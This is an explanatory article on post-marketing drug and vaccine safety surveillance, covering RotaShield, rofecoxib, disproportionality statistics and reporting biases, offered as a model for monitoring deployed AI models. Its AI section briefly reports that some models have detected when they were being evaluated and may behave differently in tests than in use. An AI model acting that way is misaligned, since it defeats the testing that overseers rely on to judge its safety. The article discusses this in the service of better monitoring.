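# Vaccine and drug safety surveillance as a model for monitoring deployed AI models

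## Why are medicines watched after approval, and why might AI models need the same?

Post-marketing safety surveillance, also called pharmacovigilance, is the monitoring of medicines and vaccines after regulators approve them and patients begin using them. It tracks adverse events, which are harmful events that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mainly do this by searching voluntary reports for unusual patterns, testing vaccination records weekly as new data arrive, and querying the insurance records of large populations. Developers of AI models face a related problem, since they test a model on a limited set of tasks and then release it to a large and varied public. The record of drug safety offers some evidence on how well monitoring after release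 can work and how often it raises false alarms.

### What trials miss

Most new medicines reach the market after no more than a few thousand people have taken them. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023, in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines, 333 for orphan medicines (which treat rare diseases) and 9,772 for vaccines. For drugs that people take long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, the recommended minimum in the international guideline is 1,000 people in total, with 300 followed for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline contains no calculation to justify those numbers.

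The rule of three gives the limits of such samples. If none of *n* people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true probability of that harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

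So if 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, that rate means 1,000 cases. The limit is about 1 in 600 for the median ordinary medicine in the European data and about 1 in 110 for the median orphan medicine. The formula applies only to events that never appeared in the trial. Events that also happen to people who do not take the drug are harder to link to it, because investigators have to show that they happen more often among people who do, which usually takes many more people.

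Even a large trial can miss a harm that affects only people the trial excluded, such as the frail, as Kulldorff and Silva (2015) point out in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, reviewed studies that had applied the entry rules of 305 trials to real groups of patients with the relevant disease. The median trial would have excluded 77% of them, most commonly because of their age, other illnesses or other medicines. The median was 96% for asthma and 35% for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The comparisons with the lowest risk of bias gave a lower average exclusion rate of about 60%.

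Some harms also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. According to the public assessment that Bouwman and colleagues consulted, 1,165 patients had used Picato, a gel for sun-damaged skin, before the EU approved it in 2012, and none had used it for more than three days. The gel left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer.

### RotaShield

The case that did most to change vaccine monitoring in the United States involved a possible side effect that the trials could neither confirm nor rule out. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children, and in the 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. On August 31, 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine from Wyeth Laboratories given at two, four and six months of age. Intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel folds into another and can block it, had occurred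 in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials and in 1 of 4,633 controls, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999). Chance could easily produce the difference between these rates, which were about 50 and 22 per 100,000. The package insert listed the condition as a possible reaction, and CDC's vaccine advisory committee asked for surveillance after licensing.

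By July 7, 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC and the FDA run jointly, held 15 reports of intussusception in infants who had received RotaShield. VAERS collects voluntary, or spontaneous, reports of suspected harm from patients, clinicians and companies, but doesn't count the people exposed. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, while reporting is optional for everyone else. X-rays or similar imaging confirmed all 15 cases. Eight infants needed surgery, and all 15 recovered. Twelve had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 after the first of the three doses.

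That clustering made the reports a signal, which is evidence of a possible new harm that is strong enough to investigate but does not establish cause. Some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, so CDC needed the background rate, which is how often an event occurs without the product. The rate in New York hospital records was 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, where an infant-year is one infant followed for one year. Wyeth estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by June 1. One week of follow-up after each dose comes to roughly 29,000 infant-years, and the background rate would produce about 15 cases in that time. VAERS had 11 cases with onset in that week among infants vaccinated before June 1, which, taken at face value, is slightly fewer than coincidence would predict.

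Both numbers in that comparison were inaccurate. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) summarizes a 2001 workshop at which researchers estimated that VAERS had captured only 47% of the cases. By then, the estimate of doses given had fallen to about 1 million. If the 47% figure applies to the early reports, the 11 cases represent about 23, compared with an expected 10. Even this probably understates the excess. The New York rate was an average over the first year of life, while most of the reported cases followed a first dose in infants two to five months old. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) explains that intussusception without vaccination is most likely between four and ten months of age. The expected number for two-month-olds should therefore have been lower.

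CDC suspected underreporting at the time and turned to active surveillance, in which researchers search the records of a defined population for harms and count both the exposed people and the events. At the health plan Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, 9,802 infants had received the vaccine. The rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never received it. The unvaccinated infants are the comparator, the group or period used to estimate the expected number of events. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative risk (RR) of about 7, or 5.7 after adjustment for age. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.7 to 50, because the rate of 314 was based on a single infant who fell ill three days after vaccination. A similar search in Minnesota found a rate of 292 per 100,000 infant-years, based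 on three infants.

CDC judged none of this conclusive, but the three sources agreed closely enough to concern the agency, and in July 1999 it recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. Wyeth stopped distribution at the same time and withdrew the product in October. According to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, the advisory committee concluded on October 22 that intussusception was significantly more frequent in the one to two weeks after vaccination, and ended its recommendation of the vaccine. Davis (2013) reports in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose by then.

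Later studies confirmed the harm and revised its size. A national study that compared infants with and without intussusception found that the odds of the condition were about 22 times higher in the 3 to 14 days after a first dose (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). Estimates of the absolute risk varied more. CDC first estimated one extra case for every 2,500 to 5,000 infants vaccinated. The national study estimated one in 4,670 to 9,474, and a study of ten managed care organizations one in 11,073. Researchers who looked only at trends in hospital admissions estimated much smaller risks, as low as one in 302,000, and proposed that the vaccine had only hastened cases that would have happened anyway. The 2001 workshop's expert panel considered that idea unproven and settled on about 1 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. At that rate, there would be about 50 extra cases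 among half a million vaccinated infants, and about one among the 10,054 infants in the original trials.

Larger trials can detect rarer harms, but they can still miss some. The FDA required the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines to run trials big enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's, and each trial enrolled 60,000 to 70,000 infants. Neither trial showed an association with intussusception. After licensing, surveillance in several countries found one, at roughly 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, a trial of 70,000 infants would have had about four extra cases at most, even if every infant had received the vaccine.

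Acting on the signal also had a downside. The advisory committee had warned that its decision might not suit countries where rotavirus kills many more children, and the virus was then causing about 450,000 deaths a year worldwide. But Yen and colleagues report that some developing countries were reluctant to test a vaccine the United States had abandoned, and that the evaluations there never took place.

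### False alarms and power

The RotaShield background rate also illustrates the trade-off in setting a monitoring rule. Suppose 100,000 infants each receive one dose of a new vaccine, and researchers follow them for a week. At 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, the researchers should expect about one case by coincidence. They will raise a signal if they see four or more.

If the vaccine is harmless, chance will still produce four or more cases about 2% of the time. Statisticians call this false-alarm probability alpha. If the vaccine triples the rate, the researchers will see four or more cases only 35% of the time. This is the rule's power, the probability that it detects a real harm of a given size. Lowering the threshold to three cases raises the power to 58% but also raises the false-alarm probability to 8%.

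More data reduce false alarms and increase power at the same time, or nearly so. With 500,000 infants, the expected number of cases is five, and a threshold of ten gives a false-alarm probability of 3% and a power of 93%. The Kaiser researchers in 1999 expected about 0.14 cases in the week after a dose, so they could learn little from a relative risk of 5.7. All these figures assume that the researchers look at the data once. If they look every week, each look adds another chance of a false alarm, and they need a different kind of test.

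### Rofecoxib and the demand for faster data

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, left the US market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack. Some researchers have argued that the risk was visible up to four years earlier, and Davis writes that thousands of patients kept receiving prescriptions in the meantime. Individual reports reveal this kind of harm poorly. Intussusception was easier to link to RotaShield because it is rare and followed the vaccine within days. Heart attacks are common among older people, many of whom take painkillers, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect the drug. An increase in such a common event shows up mainly when someone compares rates.

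RotaShield and rofecoxib persuaded federal agencies that they needed near-real-time data. CDC and four health maintenance organizations had already set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) in 1990 to link vaccination records with later diagnoses, and it eventually covered more than nine million members at a time. But its researchers usually built an elaborate dataset for each question, which could take considerable effort before any analysis began. In 2003 they tried a faster approach on old records, including RotaShield's, and in 2005 the VSD began to monitor new vaccines in near real time. For drugs, a 2007 law led the FDA to build its own network, Sentinel. The agencies also expected that a large system could reassure doctors and the public about a new product if it kept finding no problems.

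Finding harms quickly matters more after approval than before it. Kulldorff and Silva observe that a slight delay in finding a harm during a trial affects only the participants. Once a product is on the market, most of its users are outside the surveillance system, and finding a problem a few weeks or months sooner can spare many of them from harm.

### AI models before and after release

A test of an AI model before release is also a sample. If a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no instance of some harm, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones. That bound holds only if the test conversations resemble the ones users will have, and often they do not. Developers tend to pick difficult prompts on purpose, which helps them find failures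 but makes it hard to estimate how often those failures will occur in ordinary use.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that mostly catalogs gaps in current practice. It gives three reasons to measure AI systems after release: developers need to check that a system works reliably under real conditions, track outputs that nobody foresaw, and find unexpected consequences when people use the system in new settings. The report adds that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in use.

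## How can voluntary reports reveal a harm when nobody knows how many people were exposed?

CDC staff could read the 15 early reports on RotaShield one by one, but the FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year across all the products it regulates, so its reviewers need a way to decide which deserve attention. They look for disproportionality, meaning that an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people were exposed, but its result depends heavily on who sends reports and why.

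### The reporting systems

American and European regulators rely mainly on four databases: VAERS, VigiBase, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and EudraVigilance. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) gives the sizes of the first three, and the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the size of the fourth.

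| Database | Who runs it | What it covers | Reports at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAERS | CDC and the FDA | Vaccines in the United States | 2.7 million |
| FAERS | FDA | Mainly drugs, with about a fifth of reports from outside the Americas | 26.3 million |
| EudraVigilance | European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Medicines on the market or in trials in the European Economic Area | 31.3 million, on 17.9 million cases |
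| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization | Medicines and vaccines, from more than 160 countries | 42.4 million |

These totals overlap. VigiBase collects reports from national authorities, and it contains more than half of the reports in each of FAERS and VAERS. If the same pattern appears in both FAERS and VigiBase, it may come from the same patients.

The totals also depend on how people count. Panajotovikj and Mestres cut the FAERS total from 26.3 million to 20.3 million reports by removing duplicates. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, found 32.8 million on an FDA dashboard on March 11, 2026. Only about 390,000 of those had arrived that year, so most of the gap must come from differences in what each source includes.

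That dashboard is part of the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched the same day to replace FAERS and several smaller databases. AEMS publishes reports in near real time, whereas FAERS published them quarterly. AEMS also displays VAERS data. In *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, Fiscus, a physician at an association of immunization managers, notes that people still submit vaccine reports through VAERS under the same rules as before. Fiscus expects the easier access to lead to more claims of vaccine injury, whether or not evidence supports them.

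Manufacturers must report to VAERS, and according to its website, clinicians must also report certain events. The mix of reporters varies a good deal between databases. Consumers sent 53% of the FAERS reports that Panajotovikj and Mestres could classify, physicians 25% and lawyers 2.5%. In Japan's national database, physicians sent 71% and consumers 7%. European patients and consumers submitted about 6% of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025. Many reports are also incomplete. Lakhan found that 38.5% of FAERS reports lacked the patient's age, which makes it hard to adjust for differences between the people who take different drugs.

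### Three ratios from one table

To check whether a drug might cause a particular event, an analyst sorts every report in the database into a two-by-two table, by whether it names the drug and whether it mentions the event. Suppose the database holds 100,000 reports. Of the 1,000 that name the drug, 30 mention the event. Of the 99,000 reports for other drugs, 500 mention it.

| | The event | Other events only | Total |
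|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 98,500 | 99,000 |
| Total | 530 | 99,470 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of reports in the two rows:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 3.0% ÷ 0.505% ≈ 5.9

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares, dividing reports that mention the event by reports that do not:

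ROR = (*a* / *b*) ÷ (*c* / *d*) = (30 × 98,500) ÷ (970 × 500) ≈ 6.1

The two are close whenever the event accounts for a small part of both rows. Their uncertainty comes mostly from the smallest cell. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the ROR is the square root of 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*, which is 0.19 here. More than 90% of the sum under the root comes from 1/*a*. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is 4.2 to 8.9.

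The information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses for VigiBase, compares the observed number of reports with an expected number. The event appears in 530 of the 100,000 reports, or 0.53%. If the drug's reports had the same share, 5.3 of its 1,000 would mention the event. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the observed number divided by the expected number, after the analyst adds one half to each:

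IC = log₂[(30 + 0.5) ÷ (5.3 + 0.5)] ≈ 2.4

An IC of 0 means that the drug has as many reports of the event as expected, and each additional unit means a doubling.

### How the number of users cancels out

None of these formulas includes the number of people who took the drug. Suppose that *M* people took it, that each of them had a probability *r* of suffering the event, and that someone reported a fraction *q* of the cases. The number of reports of the event is then

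*a* = *M* × *r* × *q*

Other events have their own risk *r*′ and reporting fraction *q*′, so the number of reports of them is *b* = *M* × *r*′ × *q*′. *M* cancels when the analyst divides *a* by *b*, and the number of users cancels the same way in the row for other drugs. Reports of other events thus serve as a rough measure of how many people use the drug and how readily they report.

The ROR therefore equals the relative risk of the event if users of the drug have the same rate of other events as users of other drugs, and if any difference in how readily people report applies equally to the event and to all other events. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. For instance, people who take a diabetes drug have more diabetes complications than people who take antibiotics, even if the drug is harmless.

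### Small counts and shrinkage

Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 adverse event terms across four databases, which makes about 208 million possible pairs to test. For many of these pairs, the expected number of reports is far below one, so a couple of reports can produce a very large ratio of observed to expected reports.

Suppose an analyst expects 0.05 reports of a pair and finds two, a raw ratio of 40. The probability of two or more reports by chance is about 1 in 800, but if a million pairs had the same expected number, about 1,200 of them would have two or more reports by chance. An analyst who ranked pairs by raw ratio would find many of these chance results near the top of the list.

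Shrinkage reduces the problem by pulling ratios toward 1 when data are sparse. The IC formula does this by adding one half to both the observed and expected counts. With two reports against 0.05 expected, the raw ratio is 40, but the shrunken ratio is 2.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 4.5. With 200 reports against 5 expected, the raw ratio is also 40, but the shrunken ratio is still about 36. The added halves act as a little imaginary evidence that the drug is ordinary, which real reports soon outweigh.

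Analysts also look at the lower end of the 95% interval for the IC. For the pair with two reports, it is about −0.4, which is compatible with no excess. For the example with 30 reports, it is about 1.8, so even the cautious estimate is more than three times the expected number.

### The gamma-Poisson shrinker

The FDA has long used a more elaborate method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, which the statistician William DuMouchel published in 1999. It treats the number of reports for each drug-event pair as a random count with mean λ × *E*, where *E* is the expected number and λ is the underlying ratio the analyst wants to estimate. The method assumes that λ varies across all pairs according to a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves over the positive numbers. One curve can describe the many pairs with unremarkable ratios, while the other allows for a few very high ones.

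The mixture has five parameters: a shape and a rate for each curve, and the weight of one curve relative to the other. The method estimates all five from the whole database, so the amount of shrinkage depends on how much the true ratios vary there. With only one gamma curve, of shape α and rate β, the average estimate of λ after *n* reports would be (*n* + α) ÷ (*E* + β). Setting α and β to one half gives the ratio inside the IC. With two curves, the method combines two such estimates, giving more weight to the curve that better predicted the observed count.

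The usual summary is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which is the geometric average of the possible values of λ, weighted by their probability given the count. The EB05 is the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of one third to a curve with shape 0.2 and rate 0.1, and two thirds to a curve with shape 2 and rate 4. For 30 reports against 5.3 expected, the EBGM is 5.5 and the EB05 is 4.0. For two reports against 0.05 expected, the EBGM is 9.6 but the EB05 is only 1.1. With this mixture, the EBGM shrinks the two-report estimate less than the IC does.

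### Thresholds

Each method has a conventional rule for deciding which pairs a person should examine. The PRR rule came from the UK regulator in 2001, and CDC has since applied it to VAERS. The rule includes a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. A value of 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% significance level, and the value in the main example is above 100.

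| Measure | Common threshold | Body that uses it | 30 reports, 5.3 expected | 2 reports, 0.05 expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR of at least 2, chi-squared of at least 4, at least 3 reports | UK regulator (originally), CDC | Passes | Fails: too few reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, at least 3 reports for medicines under additional monitoring and 5 for others | EMA | Passes (4.2) | Fails: too few reports |
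| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Uppsala Monitoring Centre | Passes (1.8) | Fails (−0.4) |
| EBGM | EB05 of at least 2 | FDA | Passes (4.0) | Fails (1.1) |

The PRR and ROR rules need a minimum number of reports because these ratios are not shrunk toward 1 when reports are few. A PRR of 40 calculated from two reports has a lower 95% limit of about 10, so a rule based only on the interval would flag it.

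Academic researchers set their own rules, and what they call a signal is not always something a regulator would pursue. Panajotovikj and Mestres required five reports and a lower limit for the PRR above 1. *Adverse events following Synflorix vaccination*, a study of a pneumococcal vaccine, required a lower limit for the ROR above 1. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, which examined a nerve disorder in 21 years of VAERS data, was stricter and counted a signal only when four measures agreed. Requiring agreement helps to filter out chance findings from small numbers, but it offers little protection against biased reporting because all four measures use the same reports.

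When a threshold is crossed, a person at the regulator normally reviews the evidence. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as signal validation. An evaluator checks whether the effect is already known, reads the individual reports, and looks for other explanations, such as the patient's illness, other medicines, publicity or duplicate reports. The evaluator does not try to settle whether the drug caused the event. Norén and colleagues write that this stage should be quick, because its purpose is to avoid spending effort on signals that the data clearly do not support.

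### How reporting habits distort the ratio

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated how many reactions go unreported. The median was 94% of reactions, and 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. Reporting to VAERS was much more complete for RotaShield, capturing about 47% of cases.

If people fail to report the same proportion of every event for every drug, the ratio does not change, because all four cells of the table shrink by the same factor. The estimate does become less precise. With a tenth as many reports, the PRR in the example would still be 5.9, but its 95% interval would widen from 4.1–8.5 to 1.9–19.

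Uneven under-reporting is more harmful. Suppose the event is as hard to link to the drug as heart attacks were to rofecoxib, and doctors report only a third of the drug's cases they would otherwise report. Reports of the event fall from 30 to 10, out of 980 total reports for the drug, and the PRR drops from 5.9 to 2.0.

Stimulated reporting occurs when news coverage, lawsuits or official warnings prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that people who hear about side effects may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. Reporting also tends to peak in the first few years after a product's launch, a pattern researchers call the Weber effect. VAERS received 16,785 reports about shingles vaccines in 2018, soon after Shingrix became available, and 5,537 in 2023, according to *Safety profile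 of herpes zoster vaccines in the United States*. The study attributes only part of the decline to the Weber effect.

Publicity's effect on the PRR depends on which reports increase. If publicity doubles every kind of report about a drug, each event's share of the reports stays the same, and so does its PRR. If it increases reports of only one event, that event's PRR rises almost in proportion. Suppose 5 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention an event and the PRR is 1, meaning there is no excess. A news story that makes people four times as likely to report that event would raise the count to 20 among 1,015 reports and the PRR to 3.9, well past the usual threshold. The blood thinner dabigatran drew many reports of bleeding after its launch, and the FDA had to work out how much of the excess came from this kind of attention.

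A new policy may soon affect vaccine reports in the same way. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a plan that includes reimbursing doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The physician Jake Scott argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that payments will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. That seems likely for the totals, but the ratios would change only if the payments increased reporting more for some events or vaccines than for others. This is quite plausible, since doctors would probably report the events that patients already associate with a particular vaccine.

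**Masking** occurs when one product has so many reports of an event that it raises the expected number for every other product and hides their signals. Suppose again that the event appears in 5 of a drug's 1,000 reports and in 500 of the 99,000 reports for all other drugs, but that 400 of those 500 come from a single product with 4,000 reports in total. Without that product, the comparison group has 100 reports of the event among 95,000, or about 0.1%. The first drug's PRR rises from 1.0 to 4.8, which passes the threshold.

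COVID-19 vaccine reports can mask signals for other vaccines because they make up 58% of all reports in VAERS and 14% of those in VigiBase. An event often reported after COVID-19 vaccination looks common in VAERS as a whole, so it has to make up a larger share of another vaccine's reports before it stands out. Panajotovikj and Mestres left COVID-19 vaccine reports out of their disproportionality calculations. Doing so removes the masking but also prevents analysts from comparing those vaccines with others.

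**Duplicates.** One case can produce several reports if the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer each send one, or if nobody links a follow-up to the original. If the two reports in the shrinkage example each arrived three times, the analyst would see six reports, while the expected number would hardly change. The shrunken ratio would rise from 4.5 to about 12, and the lower limit of the IC from −0.4 to about 2. Two patients would then be enough to cross a threshold designed to prevent signals based on so few cases. Duplicates among the other drugs' reports of the event lower the ratio instead.

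Duplicate reports are hard to remove because databases usually lack names, and separate cases can look alike. After a vaccination campaign, many people of the same age may report a fever on the same day after the same vaccine. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, trained an algorithm for VigiBase that gives more weight to matches on rare details than on common ones. When it flagged two vaccine reports as duplicates, it was right 92% of the time, and it found 80% to 85% of the known duplicates in the test sets. For drugs, it was right only 54% of the time and found between 40% and 86%, depending on the country or agency that supplied the test cases. The algorithm still outperforms the earlier method, but an analyst who deleted every drug report it flagged would discard many genuine cases.

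Anyone who downloads VAERS data has to take similar care. Since May 2025, the public files have included additional reports from other people about the same patient, vaccine and dose. These reports appear as extra rows, but CDC warns that they do not represent new events.

### Why the result is never an incidence rate

An incidence rate is the number of new cases divided by the number of people exposed, or by the total time researchers followed them. Voluntary reports capture an unknown fraction of the cases, include some events that the product did not cause, and usually don't show how many people were exposed. The FDA warns users of its AEMS dashboard that the data alone cannot establish event rates or support comparisons of rates between products. Public databases of AI incidents also lack the data needed to calculate rates.

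Disproportionality works because the number of people exposed cancels out, so it can't give the rate of reports per user. Suppose two drugs both have the report counts in the example, but a million people took the first and 10,000 took the second. Both have a PRR of 5.9, but the first has 30 reports per million users and the second has 3,000, a hundredfold difference that no calculation from the table could reveal.

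A PRR can even fall because a drug is more harmful. If the drug in the example also caused enough severe nausea to produce 2,000 more reports, the event would make up 30 of 3,000 reports instead of 30 of 1,000. The PRR would drop from 5.9 to just under 2, below the conventional threshold, although the risk of the event had not changed. A drug that tripled the rate of every adverse event could have a PRR of 1 for all of them.

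Knowing the number of doses supplies the denominator but not the share of cases that people reported. CDC had reliable counts of COVID-19 vaccine doses during the public health emergency, so researchers could divide reports by doses to get a reporting rate. If that rate were 100 per million doses and every report described a real case, the incidence would be about 210 per million if people had reported 47% of cases, as they did for RotaShield, and about 1,700 per million if they had reported 6%, the median in Hazell and Shakir's review.

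## What have voluntary reports caught, missed and got wrong?

Many of the warnings that regulators add to a medicine after approval began with voluntary reports. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, puts the share at "maybe 60 to 70 percent" in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). It is harder to say how often the signals behind those warnings were correct, because regulators act on many that nobody has checked independently.

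### What regulators do with their signals

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the potential safety signals it finds in its reports database, FAERS. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed up all 603 signals published between 2008 and 2019, a median of 48 a year. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them. It acted on 322 of those (78%), almost always by changing the drug's label. It also issued a public communication about 59.

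That 78% is not a positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true), because FDA staff discarded weaker candidates before publishing the list, and the agency's rules let it add a warning on reasonable evidence, before anyone has established cause. So Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for outside evidence on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% were case reports or case series, which are much the same kind of evidence as the original reports. Of the 76 signals that the FDA had resolved, 57 had relevant published research. At least one study corroborated the FDA's decision for 17 of the 57, or 30%. Sentinel had published relevant assessments for only four signals, and none corroborated the FDA's decision.

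The researchers suggest that the FDA relies on evidence it does not publish, or that it should evaluate signals more thoroughly, and both could be true. But the other 40 decisions were not necessarily mistaken, since a reaction that affects one user in 50,000 can be real but too rare for most studies to detect.

The FDA's list leaves out the candidates its staff rejected early, but the European Medicines Agency publishes how many it rejects. In 2025 it reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. Screening EudraVigilance produced 68% of them, and the scientific literature 27%. The agency closed 894 (74%) without validating them, kept 99 under watch and sent 33 to its safety committee. The other 175 were still open at the end of the year.

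National regulators validated another 27, so the committee assessed 60 signals and had reached an outcome on 39 by the end of the year. For 26 it recommended new product information, covering harms that ranged from circulatory shock with a common antibiotic combination to eyelash growth with a lung cancer drug. One signal, about elderly people who needed hospital care after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review. The remaining 12 needed only routine monitoring. The committee acted on 69% of the signals it finished assessing, not far from the FDA's 78%, but only about 3% of the agency's potential signals reached the committee.

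Screening by manufacturers added very little. In a pilot that began in February 2018, the European Medicines Agency had companies screen EudraVigilance, its database of suspected side effects, for selected medicines and report any signals they found. By the end of 2025, European regulators had received 61 stand-alone notifications from companies. They considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The pilot ended when the European Commission dropped the requirement to submit them.

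### A test against known harms

A better way to measure accuracy is to run a detection rule on old reports and compare its alarms with harms that regulators later recognized. Alvarez, Hidalgo and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in EudraVigilance post-authorization data*, did this with the PRR. They listed the adverse reactions that regulators added to the product information of 191 medicines between September 2003 and March 2007, kept the 405 medically important ones, and worked out when the PRR would first have flagged each.

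| Result for the 405 known reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PRR flagged it before regulators raised it | 217 | 54% |
| PRR flagged it later | 79 | 20% |
| PRR did not flag it during the study | 109 | 27% |

The rule's sensitivity, the share of real harms it detected, was 73% including late alarms and 54% without them. The 217 early detections gained an average of 2.45 years. Averaged over all 405 reactions, counting the rest as zero, the gain was about 1.3 years.

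Over the same period the rule produced 1,561 alarms that needed an evaluator's attention, and about 14% of them caught a harm early. The share that were true was probably higher, because some alarms matched reactions that regulators already knew about, and others may have pointed to real harms that nobody had confirmed by 2007.

The estimated gain in time is probably too high, because it assumes that an evaluator who saw the alarm would have recognized the problem at once. A PRR can cross its threshold on three reports, and a careful evaluator might well have waited for more. Alvarez and colleagues could clearly explain why the PRR had not come first for 111 of the 188 other reactions, but not for the remaining 77. They concluded that regulators should use the statistics alongside their established methods.

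A different formula would probably not have done much better. Researchers tested 15 detection rules, based on five measures of disproportionality, on seven databases belonging to companies and regulators. No measure was consistently best, and the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of measure. Every rule also became less precise as a product aged, presumably because most of the real reactions had already been found while chance kept producing false alarms.

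Searches of health records have contributed even fewer first detections. Norén and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% were based on epidemiological data, and in most of those cases the data helped to assess a signal that first came from another source. Three vaccine harms help to explain why people so often notice a problem before record searches detect it.

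### Clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine on February 27, 2021. On April 13, CDC and the FDA recommended pausing its use while they investigated six reports to VAERS. Each described a woman aged 18 to 48 who had developed a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low platelet count 6 to 13 days after vaccination. One of the women had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses by then.

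The number of brain clots alone would not have been very striking. Estimates of the background rate run from about 2 to 16 per million people a year, so up to four cases could have occurred by coincidence in the two weeks after 6.8 million doses. The cases stood out because the patients also had low platelets, which a routine blood count was enough to show. Platelets help blood to clot, so doctors normally expect a patient who is short of them to bleed. Those who saw both problems in a young woman knew that the combination was unusual.

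They also knew what to look for, because in March doctors in Norway, Germany and Austria had described the same combination in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology. German and Norwegian laboratories had found antibodies in these patients that activate platelets, much like those in a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin. The European Medicines Agency listed the condition as a very rare side effect on April 7, six days before the American pause. The pause gave CDC time to warn doctors not to use heparin, the usual treatment for a clot, because it might make these patients worse.

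The VSD was too small to find the problem this quickly. Its nine million members were about 3% of the US population, so at the national vaccination rate they would have received about 185,000 of the 6.8 million doses. The early reports showed just under one case per million doses, which meant an expected 0.16 cases among VSD members. VAERS, by contrast, accepted reports from the whole country.

The early reports also understated the risk. On April 23, when 15 cases were known, CDC's advisers supported resuming vaccination with a warning. By the end of August, CDC had confirmed 54 cases, eight of them fatal, among 14.1 million doses, or about 3.8 per million, four times the rate at the time of the pause. In April, many recipients had been vaccinated too recently to have fallen ill, and doctors elsewhere may have missed cases before the publicity. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine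 to people who could not or would not take a different one.

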